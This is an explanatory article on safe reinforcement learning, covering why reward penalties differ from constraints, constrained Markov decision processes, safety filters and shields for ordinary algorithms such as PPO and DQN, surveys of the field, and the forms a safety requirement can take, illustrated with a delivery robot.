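# Safe Reinforcement Learning and the Problem of Making Ordinary Algorithms Safe to Deploy

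## What reinforcement learning optimises and what safety adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total score. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots and manage energy storage. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm that the agent must respect "during the learning and/or deployment processes" (García and Fernández, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). Much of the research in this field is on new learning algorithms, but people who want a trained agent often start from a general-purpose algorithm written without a safety requirement in mind.

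### Agent, reward and return

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, such as a robot's joint angles or the pixels on a screen, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

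A Markov decision process describes this arrangement mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the rewards along it add up to the return. Later rewards usually count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its value. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the quantity that the agent tries to maximise, the expected discounted return. Written out term by term, it is

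$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

where π is the policy and $r_t$ is the reward at step t, counting from 0. The symbol that matters most for safety is the 𝔼, which takes the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce. In an average, many small gains can pay for a rare disaster.

The agent starts out knowing neither the probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to explore, which means trying actions, including bad ones, to find out what they are worth.

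Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If this "reward hypothesis" holds without conditions, safety is only a matter of choosing the right rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under which it holds, rather than affirm or refute it outright. Safety requirements are a good place to look for problems with the hypothesis.

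### Four ordinary algorithms

From here on, "ordinary algorithm" means one that maximises reward and has no separate safety requirement in its objective. Four such algorithms will come up repeatedly.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate the return from taking each available action in the current state and acting as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm stores past steps, replays random samples of them, and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The network used only the pixels and the game score (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

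Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average from that state, and makes the better actions more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) added a clip that removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage, such as 20%, in one update. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls PPO one of the most popular algorithms that learn from fresh data collected by the policy being trained, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes it as the starting point for training language models.

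Descriptions of PPO often say that it "constrains" the policy, meaning that it limits the distance between the old policy and the new one. This limit doesn't ensure safety, because it allows a new policy that crashes slightly more often and earns slightly more reward. PPO enforces the limit by clipping its objective, which protects learning progress. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

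Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible". The bonus improves exploration, and the paper cites earlier work that found such policies robust to errors in a model. But the bonus applies in every state, including those next to a hazard, and only the reward can discourage random actions there.

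An algorithm that keeps choosing the highest of several noisy estimates will, on average, choose one that is too high. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) therefore designed TD3 to train two estimators, use the lower of the two values, and update the policy less often than the estimators. They write that this leads to "safer policy updates", where "safer" means that learning is less likely to go wrong, not that the agent is less likely to cause harm in its environment.

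None of these objectives includes a hard limit such as "never exceed this speed, whatever the reward". The designer has to express anything the agent should avoid through the reward, where it is traded off against everything else the reward counts.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast route earns 1 on every trip, but 1% of trips end in a crash, for which the designer subtracts 50, so its expected return is 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 per trip. The safe route never crashes and earns 0.4. An algorithm that maximises expected return is working correctly when it settles on the fast route, even though the robot will crash on about one trip in a hundred.

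A large enough penalty would reverse the choice, but the designer needs to know the crash rate to set it. With a 1% crash rate, the penalty K must satisfy 1 − 0.01K < 0.4, so it must exceed 60. This threshold is the fast route's 0.6 advantage divided by the crash rate, not a measure of how bad a crash is. If the true rate is 0.2%, the penalty must exceed 300, and if it is 5%, anything above 12 is enough. In a realistic task, the crash rate depends on a policy that training has not yet produced.

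Why not simply make the penalty enormous? Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, discuss the usual objection: an agent that is still a poor driver may correctly learn that it should not drive, and then it never gets the practice it needs. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or raising the weight on collisions gradually as the agent improves. Some training set-ups would also defeat a large penalty altogether. For their Atari experiments Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so penalties of 50, 60 and 6,000 would all have counted as −1. (The same rule would have turned the safe route's 0.4 into 1, and the safe route would have won by accident.)

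If a penalty of 50 correctly reflects the harm of a crash, the fast route is better and nothing needs repair. Penalties work where people agree on how much the harm should count. But many requirements set a limit, such as "at most one crash in a thousand trips", which is supposed to hold however much reward the deliveries earn.

Published reward functions suggest that designers do get the penalty for crashing badly wrong. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, of which nine allowed the relevant calculation. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. For each function, they also calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as staying parked, the same kind of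 calculation as the 60 above. None of the nine distances was longer than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. Even under the strictest function, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have scored at least as well as staying parked. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, so comparing it with real roads is unfair, and the figures describe reward functions in research papers, not cars in traffic. For eight papers, the designers explained how they had chosen their rewards, and in every case they had tuned them by trial and error.

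### Giving harm its own number

The standard alternative takes harm out of the reward. A cost is a number, separate from reward, that records harm or rule-breaking at a step. A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the agent maximises reward while expected total cost stays within a budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it the prevalent formalism in the field and credit it to a 1999 work by the mathematician Eitan Altman. There may be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. If $C_{i,t}$ is the cost of kind i at step t, and $d_i$ is the budget for that kind, the problem is

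$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, C_{i,0} + \gamma C_{i,1} + \gamma^2 C_{i,2} + \cdots \right] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

In the delivery robot example, a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.005 crashes per trip. The designer no longer has to choose a reward penalty for crashing. The best policy takes the fast route on a random half of its trips, which uses exactly the full budget and earns an average reward of 0.7.

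No fixed penalty will make the robot prefer the same half-and-half split. It always takes the fast route if the penalty is below 60 and the safe route if it is above 60. At exactly 60, both routes are worth 0.4, so a half-and-half split scores the same as any other mixture.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise, and that such a problem cannot in general be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of problems that includes constrained ones: no reward function that stays fixed over time can express them. So the reward hypothesis fails for these goals if it requires one fixed reward over the original states and actions.

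The result rules out a fixed penalty, but it does not rule out reusing the machinery of ordinary algorithms. Both works also describe an alternative in which the weight on the cost keeps changing during training in response to the policy's behaviour.

Two difficulties remain even with the right formulation. The first, according to the blog post, is that randomisation is hard to defend in public. A company might be reluctant to explain that a coin toss had sent the robot down the dangerous road. The second is that the budget applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash on a particular run.

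### When safety must hold, and how firmly

A requirement may apply while the agent is learning, once it is in use, or both. The timing matters because ordinary algorithms learn which actions are bad by taking them. In the Atari experiments, the agent chose entirely at random at first, and after a million frames it still took one action in ten at random. That is harmless in a game, but Achiam and colleagues give the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a product in a factory, where free exploration could damage the arm or the plant, or hurt people nearby. If training happens in simulation, violations (events in which the agent breaks the stated requirement) harm nobody, and only the finished policy has to be safe. If training or fine-tuning happens on real equipment, the agent has to be safe both while it learns and afterwards.

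Safety guarantees also vary in strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels, using a function c that is zero or negative whenever the system respects the requirement.

A soft guarantee encourages compliance with a limit, either by penalising violations or by bounding the expected total cost. The constrained Markov decision process, the field's standard formalism, therefore belongs to the weakest level in this classification.

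A probabilistic guarantee requires Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at each time step, for some chosen p. Even when p is high, a violation can be likely over a long run. If a policy stays within the limit with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to stay among the acceptable states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

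A hard guarantee requires c ≤ 0 at every step. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses mobile robots to illustrate how soft and hard constraints differ. A soft constraint limits the number of crashes per run, while a hard constraint requires that the robot never hit a pedestrian.

Stronger safety guarantees require more knowledge of the system. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that soft methods need no model of the system, since the agent learns about danger from experience. Hard guarantees need a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, and they hold only if that model is right. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft methods during training and hard checks on actions during execution. This is sensible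 advice for someone who trains in simulation and has a good model, but it is much less helpful without either.

### Wrapping or redesigning

One response is to build a different algorithm. Achiam and colleagues developed constrained policy optimisation, which replaces the usual update with one that maximises the gain in reward while keeping the predicted cost within a set limit. The user has to train with this new algorithm. Even then, it guarantees only that the constraints are nearly satisfied at each update, and the constraints apply to average costs.

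A wrapper is any mechanism outside the learning algorithm that limits or changes what the agent can do, so the algorithm's code stays the same. One example is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes any it classifies as unsafe. For the delivery robot, a wrapper could be a gate that closes the fast route on icy mornings. The policy would still choose the fast route, but the gate would block it. The same gate would work whether the policy was trained with DQN or PPO, even if its training code had been lost. But someone has to specify when the road is dangerous, which the ordinary algorithm does not require.

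A designer who does not want to switch algorithms can also keep the PPO code unchanged and retrain the policy on the reward minus the cost.

Can someone using an ordinary algorithm make its policy safe without replacing the algorithm, and what would they need to know about the system to do so?

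## How the literature has grown and how surveys sort it

There seems to be no published count of safe reinforcement learning papers by year. Researchers have counted related sets of papers, such as those with hard guarantees, those about risk, or all those on reinforcement learning. These counts leave little doubt that the field has grown, but they don't show how much of the work is useful to someone who wants to keep using an ordinary algorithm. Surveys are a better guide, although most sort methods by their mathematics rather than by what a user would have to change.

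### Counting the papers

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) come closest to a yearly count in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. They searched six digital libraries for papers from January 2017 to August 2022 that mentioned safe reinforcement learning, or that combined reinforcement learning with risk sensitivity or risk management. They found 418 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 72. Of these, 2 are from 2017, 9 from 2018, 10 from 2019, 14 from 2020, 22 from 2021 and 15 from the first eight months of 2022.

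The totals are small because the inclusion criteria were strict. Each paper had to come from a peer-reviewed AI venue, contain an experiment, and either propose a new reinforcement learning approach or extend an existing one. The last condition probably excluded papers that trained a policy with an ordinary algorithm, such as plain PPO, and then tested it thoroughly for safety.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues identified 178 risks in the same 72 papers. In 112 cases the bad outcome was certain once the agent took the action in question, as when it steps into a hole. Only four risks had a probability between 1% and 10%, and none had a probability below 1%, though they could not assign a frequency to 35 risks. The delivery robot's crash, with a probability of 1%, would have been among the rarest risks in the sample. An agent that learns by trial and error soon encounters a harm that always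 follows a particular action, but it may finish training without encountering a rare one.

Krasowski and colleagues ran a narrower search for methods with hard guarantees. They searched Scopus and IEEE Xplore for English-language papers on reinforcement learning with "learning" in the title, together with a word beginning "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". They found 620 papers, judged 160 relevant from the titles and abstracts, and on closer reading counted 47 with methods that guarantee safety during both training and operation. Only a few of the 47 include physical experiments.

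The 620 papers are only part of the field. The search would have missed *Constrained Policy Optimization*, one of the field's best-known papers, because its title has none of the required words. Krasowski and colleagues also left out papers that only verify a policy after training. That choice makes sense in a survey of safe learning, but it excludes work that applies directly to policies trained with ordinary algorithms.

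Reinforcement learning as a whole has grown about as fast as the conferences that publish it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five large AI conferences. They counted about 138 reinforcement learning papers in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025. Over the same period, the conferences grew from 2,445 papers to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from about 5.6% to 6.1%. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that language model training accounts for some of the recent increase. None of the five conferences specialises in robotics or control, where much of the work on safety filters appears, so these figures are a poor proxy for the growth of safe reinforcement learning.

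Counts of AI safety research are little help in measuring the growth of safe reinforcement learning. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 scholarly articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, with growth of 315% over the period, but gives no separate figure for safe reinforcement learning. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by their citations and searched the groups for safety topics. Their search terms included "unsafe exploration", but the robustness clusters they found dealt mainly with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. They warn that some safety work may sit inside clusters on ordinary deep reinforcement learning, where their method would miss it.

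A more recent classification covers every paper accepted at the ICLR and ICML conferences from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It contains 2,328 AI safety papers in 17 subdomains, which include interpretability, red-teaming and AI welfare but not safe reinforcement learning. A language model assigned the categories from titles and abstracts, so papers on safe reinforcement learning may be in other subdomains or outside the safety category.

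Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give a very different picture. They gathered 2,783 papers, mostly from searches of peer-reviewed research completed in November 2023, and kept 383. When they mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts, safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters. The difference probably comes from their definition of AI safety, which was meant to include conventional engineering research, such as the control of machines under constraints. Most of the studies in the cluster used simulated environments, and the review found relatively little real-world testing of AI systems with physical bodies. The review also excluded papers tied to one application, which may have removed some of the practical work.

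### What the surveys sort by

García and Fernández divided the field in 2015 into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. Later surveys still start from this division.

They list four kinds of changed objective. A worst-case objective ranks policies by the lowest return they could produce. A risk-sensitive objective balances the return against a measure of risk, such as its variance or the probability of entering an error state. A constrained objective maximises the return within limits, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The fourth kind uses measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

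An example that García and Fernández take from Matthias Heger's work in the 1990s shows how much the choice of objective can matter. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. Another always returns 310 + 2γ. An algorithm that maximises expected return selects the first policy because its expected return is one point higher, while an algorithm that maximises the worst-case return selects the second.

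Methods that change exploration mostly use outside knowledge. The designer can give the agent a better starting point than random behaviour, derive a policy from demonstrations, or provide a teacher that suggests actions during training. A smaller group of methods uses a measure of risk to guide exploration. Some of these methods began outside safety research. For example, the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition put copies of error-free teacher policies into the initial population of an evolutionary algorithm, which sped up learning and, as a side effect, reduced crashes.

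The two branches overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. Both branches describe changes to learning, which is a bigger problem for a user with a finished policy. The scheme has no category for checking a policy after training or attaching a safeguard to it. The closest thing is the teacher, which may be a simple controller that supplies an action whenever it detects that one is needed. That controller would be a kind of wrapper if it were used during operation instead of training.

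Later papers have revised the scheme. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) renames the branches "reward shaping" and "safe exploration" and adds adversarial training and retraining. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and Cheng (2023) add offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from stored data without acting in the environment. This removes the danger during training, but the resulting policy can still be unsafe when deployed.

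Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, organise their survey around five questions:

- How can policy optimisation find a safe policy?
- How much training data does this take?
- What applications exist?
- Which benchmarks allow a fair comparison?
- What challenges remain?

Gu and colleagues then separate methods that use a model of the environment from those that don't. Their five questions cover more topics than a list of algorithms would, and they say that few studies address the amounts of data or the benchmarks, especially for industrial use. But in the first question they assume that the user will search for a new policy, and none of the five covers how to make an existing policy safe.

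Much of the later literature concentrates on constrained objectives. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress. A shared formalism makes results easier to compare, but it also encourages survey writers to treat the constrained objective, one of García and Fernández's four, as if it were most of the field.

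*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers only constrained methods and sorts them by the form of the constraint. The seven forms differ in whether a limit applies to a total or to every step, and whether it must hold on average or with certainty. For each form, the survey lists representative algorithms, any theoretical guarantees, and available software.

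Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods for meeting the most popular form of constraint, a limit on expected total cost, while learning from live interaction. Twelve of them have no theoretical guarantee of safety, either during training or after it. Constrained policy optimisation is one of the 12, although its designers proved a limited guarantee. Wachi and colleagues say that the easiest option is to use a well-maintained software library, but those libraries mostly cover limits on totals. They include none of the listed methods that impose a limit at every step, so anyone using those methods has to rely on the original researchers' code, if there is any.

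Kushwaha and colleagues, who released their survey in 2025 and revised it in April 2026, also build on constrained Markov decision processes but extend the subject to several agents learning together. They describe the single-agent problem as relatively well studied, and three of their five open problems concern multiple agents. They describe safety filters as external mechanisms that designers often use when a limit must hold at every step, since such limits are hard to learn. This is the most relevant part of the survey for a user with one robot and a PPO policy, but they mention it only briefly because their focus is training.

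Krasowski and colleagues sort methods first by the strength of their guarantees. They then sort those with hard guarantees by whether they replace an unsafe action, move it to the nearest safe one, or rule it out before the agent chooses. This scheme addresses wrappers directly, but its scope is limited because a method must protect the agent during both training and operation to be included, and hard guarantees require a model. Less demanding safeguards with weaker guarantees receive only a short overview.

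*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods for agents that keep learning while their environment changes, and classifies them by how their safety mechanism handles that change. It does not cover policies that are trained once and then frozen, even though their environment can change too.

Yamagata's (2024) review of safe and robust reinforcement learning addresses practitioners more directly, with a checklist of design choices and a workflow for development and deployment. It is for people designing a system, who can still choose their algorithm.

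### Sorting by what the user has to change

Someone who already has an ordinary algorithm needs to know which parts of it they can keep. The table below sorts the same methods on that basis, using the delivery robot as an example.

| What the user alters | For the delivery robot | Does the ordinary algorithm's code stay the same? | Does the policy need new training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective, through the reward | Subtract a weighted cost for each crash | Yes | Yes |
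| The update rule | Train with constrained policy optimisation instead of PPO | No | Yes |
| The environment | Add a rule that interrupts dangerous trips during training | Yes | Yes |
| The executed action | Put a gate on the fast route | Usually | No, although training with the gate is possible |
| Nothing, except for a test before release | Count crashes over many trial trips | Yes | Only if the policy fails |

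Changing the objective sometimes requires changing the algorithm too. Constrained objectives can leave it unchanged, since PPO can train on the reward minus a weighted cost while a separate procedure adjusts the weight. The same method can handle the probability of entering an error state if the designer assigns a cost of 1 when the agent enters such a state and ends the run there. Variance is harder because it depends on how returns differ between whole runs, which no fixed reward at each step can capture directly.

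Heger's worst-case method needs a different update rule altogether. If $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate for action a in state s, r is the reward it receives and s′ is the next state, the rule is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

DQN moves its estimate of an action's value up or down towards the latest evidence, but Heger's rule can only lower the estimate, so one unlucky outcome counts against an action permanently. García and Fernández report that the method was extremely pessimistic in a later experiment, which used a simulated world with a cliff and some randomness. They group it with constrained objectives as a change to what the agent maximises. However, a PPO user could adopt many constrained objectives by editing the reward, but would have to write a new algorithm to use Heger's rule.

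Other methods modify the update without replacing it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) starts from a policy that is already safe on one task and computes a region around it in parameter space where every policy provably satisfies that task's safety specification. The user can then adapt the policy to a new task with any gradient-based algorithm, but must clip the parameters back into the region after each update. This requires access to the algorithm's training loop. The user also needs a safe policy to begin with, which many users don't have.

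*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proposes SAILR, a method that changes the environment by adding a rule that decides when to intervene. The original task and this rule together form a new task without constraints, and an off-the-shelf algorithm trains on it. The method can ensure safety in both training and deployment, but only if the intervention rule belongs to a suitable class and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for the new task. The user can design the rule to meet the first condition, but the second depends on how well training went, which is difficult to establish for a large neural network.

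Methods that alter the executed action require the least change to the learning algorithm, but some still require it. For example, when unsafe actions are ruled out in advance for DQN, Krasowski and colleagues also restrict the learning update so that it considers only the safe actions in the next state. That is a small edit, but they warn that building such restrictions into a particular algorithm is "not trivial".

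Most research on these methods also assumes that the filter is present from the start. Krasowski and colleagues compare 21 approaches that are not specific to one application, including their own, and mark only one as for deployment alone. This is partly because their definition requires safety during training. Many practitioners, however, add a filter to a policy that already exists, and the survey offers little evidence about that case.

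Tests before release are nearly absent from the surveys of safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández have no category for them, Krasowski and colleagues exclude them, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues exclude studies that test a policy without proposing a new learning approach. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose review is broader, include work on safety verification in their third-largest group of methods, alongside benchmarks and frameworks for finding vulnerabilities. The near absence of tests elsewhere mostly reflects the surveys' focus on learning methods, so it is weak evidence that such tests don't exist.

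Two kinds of help fit none of the five rows because they change what the algorithm starts from. The user can supply a sensible initial policy, which an ordinary algorithm can use without modification, or stored data, which suits DQN better than PPO. Neither limits what the finished policy may do.

An engineer who can retrain the policy can use the methods in any row except the update rule and keep the ordinary algorithm mostly intact. One with only the finished policy can change the executed action or run a test.

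### Who says that ordinary algorithms are neglected

None of these surveys says outright that researchers have left ordinary algorithms without protection. Wachi and colleagues come closest when they write that the past decade of research has concentrated on developing new algorithms, but their complaint is that these algorithms use different definitions of the constraint, which makes the field hard to follow. They respond with a clearer account of how the definitions relate. They advise practitioners to state the constraint, then either choose an existing algorithm that suits it or develop a new one. They briefly mention shielding as a use for constraints written in formal languages, but they do not include the option of keeping PPO and wrapping it in a safeguard.

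A more direct version comes from control engineering. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, observe that most reinforcement learning methods, particularly the most popular ones, cannot account for explicit limits on states and actions. Real machines have such limits, so this is a serious obstacle to using the popular methods outside simulation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (the shielding article) gives a reason penalties don't solve the problem. Even an agent that has stopped exploring and acts on its best knowledge isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

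Convenience is another argument for using ordinary algorithms. According to the SAILR paper, its method is easier to implement and more stable than typical approaches based on constrained optimisation because it reuses existing algorithms. If that holds generally, users who switch to a newly designed safe algorithm give up reliable tools as well as familiar ones. However, the comparison concerns one method and comes from the people who proposed it.

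These authors identify a weakness in ordinary algorithms and then offer an add-on for them, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that no such add-ons exist. Wabersich and Zeilinger say that their filter turns a system with constraints into a safe one without constraints, to which any reinforcement learning algorithm applies "out-of-the-box". Shielding uses the same idea. Like the gate on the delivery robot's fast route, a shield works regardless of which algorithm trained the policy.

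This is convincing as a claim about safety. Krasowski and colleagues' argument for methods with hard guarantees does not involve the learner. The system starts in a state with at least one verified action, and verified actions lead only to states that also have one, so the filter always has a safe action available. Even an untrained network, though useless, is therefore safe behind a correct filter.

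A filter that replaces actions can be used with any learning algorithm, but it can suit some of them badly because the agent experiences the results of choices it did not make. Krasowski and colleagues note that this might cause problems for algorithms such as PPO, which are designed for data from the current policy, while algorithms that can learn from other sources of experience should work better.

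The claim also does not cover which systems a filter can protect. The early shield that Krasowski and colleagues describe works only for small sets of discrete states, because the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of states.

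## Stating the safety requirement

The user has to state the safety requirement as a condition on things the system can measure. "Don't hurt anyone" doesn't specify which actions a filter should block or which outcomes a test should count as failures. The form of the condition also matters, because two requirements that contain the same number can permit very different behaviour.

### Five forms

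Suppose that an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, produces a cost $c_t \ge 0$ at each step t, and let C be the total for the episode. The constrained Markov decision process sets a budget d on the expected total, written here without the discount factor:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A limit at every step ignores totals and averages. It requires

$$c_t \le \xi \quad \text{for every } t$$

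where ξ might be a maximum speed or temperature. The limit can also change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

A bound on the probability of any failure treats all failures alike and limits how often an episode contains one:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent enters an unsafe state at any step}) \le \delta$$

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst outcomes. For the worst fraction α of episodes, the requirement is

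$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \le d$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. Averaging the ten highest costs from 100 episodes gives an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1. The meaning of α varies between papers. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), α is the fraction of episodes left out of the average, so the same quantity would have α = 0.9.

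Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. A rule for the delivery robot might be that after a collision alarm it must not move until someone resets it:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{alarm} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{move}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{reset})\big)$$

**G** means "always", ¬ means "not", and **W** means "until, if ever". Whether the robot may move now depends on what happened earlier, which the current camera image may not show. A small program can track whether an alarm is still waiting for a reset, add that information to the state, and assign a cost of 1 whenever the robot moves before the reset. An ordinary algorithm can then train on this cost like any other.

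### What a budget of 25 permits

A policy that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10% has an average cost of 25, so it meets a budget of 25. Its CVaR at α = 0.1, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, is 250, ten times the budget. If each step can cost at most 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a policy can also meet this budget while breaking the rule at every step of one episode in forty.

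A safety theorem that holds "with high probability" may still allow policies that exceed the safety limit on some runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves that with high probability every policy chosen during learning meets the limit on average, which does not guarantee that every run meets it.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the gap between average cost and cost in the worst episodes for algorithms that train with a cost budget. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On one navigation task, constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On another navigation task, a version of SAC with an adjustable penalty on cost averaged 8, and its worst tenth averaged 76. The ratios of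 tail to average cost are rough, because each policy's tail estimate comes from ten episodes and most results come from three training runs. But none of the methods kept its worst tenth within the budget on any navigation task.

A user who sets the stricter tail limit may find that no available method meets it. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods met the limit and still performed well. But on the navigation task that Tetteh and Fleming studied most closely, stronger constraints pushed the return towards zero while the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

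### Which forms convert into which

Wachi and colleagues worked out when one form of requirement can replace another. A form converts into another if, for any limit in the first, some limit in the second accepts exactly the same policies. Their main device is the remaining budget. Let $\eta_t$ be what is left before step t, so that without discounting

$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - c_t$$

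Costs are never negative, so an episode's total stays within ξ exactly when $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. A robot that has accumulated a cost of 20 against a limit of 25 may incur at most 5 on the next step. The limit on each episode's total cost thus becomes a limit at every step, which is convenient because a filter checks one action at a time. The user only has to keep a running total. A per-step limit with a changing threshold therefore covers both limits on totals and fixed per-step limits, provided that these limits must hold with certainty.

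Wachi and colleagues give a parallel result for averages, in which a budget on expected total cost becomes a series of limits on the expected cost of each step. This version is much less useful in practice, because each threshold is the average budget remaining across all the runs the policy could produce. The threshold therefore depends on the policy and can't be set in advance. With a budget of 1 over two steps, for example, one acceptable policy has a cost of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and another has the reverse. Fixed limits of 1 per step would accept both, but would also accept a policy with a total cost of 2, while fixed limits of 0.5 per step would reject both acceptable policies. A filter with data from only one run can't compute the right threshold either.

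The probability of any failure can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a user who limits that number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 0.01. But this limit can be far too strict. If the robot ends up in a ditch on 1% of runs and sits there for 50 steps, the probability of failure is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Ending the episode at the first failure makes the two equal, because the number of unsafe steps is then either 0 or 1.

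The definition of CVaR shows how it relates to the seven forms in that survey, which doesn't include it. The worst tenth of episodes can't have a lower average cost than all episodes, so a policy that meets the tail limit also meets the ordinary budget with the same d. At most 10% of its episodes can exceed d. A policy can satisfy both of these conditions and still fail the tail limit, as the policy with 250 in its worst tenth shows.

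### Choosing a form

| Requirement | When it suits | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on expected total cost | Harm that adds up and can be averaged over many runs, such as wear on a motor | A cost signal at each step and a budget |
| Limit at every step | Physical limits that one breach could make serious, such as speed near people | A measurable quantity and a threshold |
| Bound on the probability of any failure | A single event that matters more than its duration, such as a crash | A failure detector, an episode length and an acceptable probability |
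| CVaR | Harm that varies widely between runs, where the bad runs matter most | A cost signal, a budget, a fraction α and many complete episodes |
| Temporal-logic rule | Rules about order or timing, such as waiting for a reset | The formal rule and a detector for each event it mentions |

According to Wachi and colleagues, requirements that must hold with certainty usually bring more safety but less reward than requirements on averages, and the choice between them depends on the application. For the delivery robot, a sensible combination would be a budget for scuffed parcels and a per-step limit on speed near pedestrians. If a single budget covered both, the robot could make up for speeding by handling parcels carefully.

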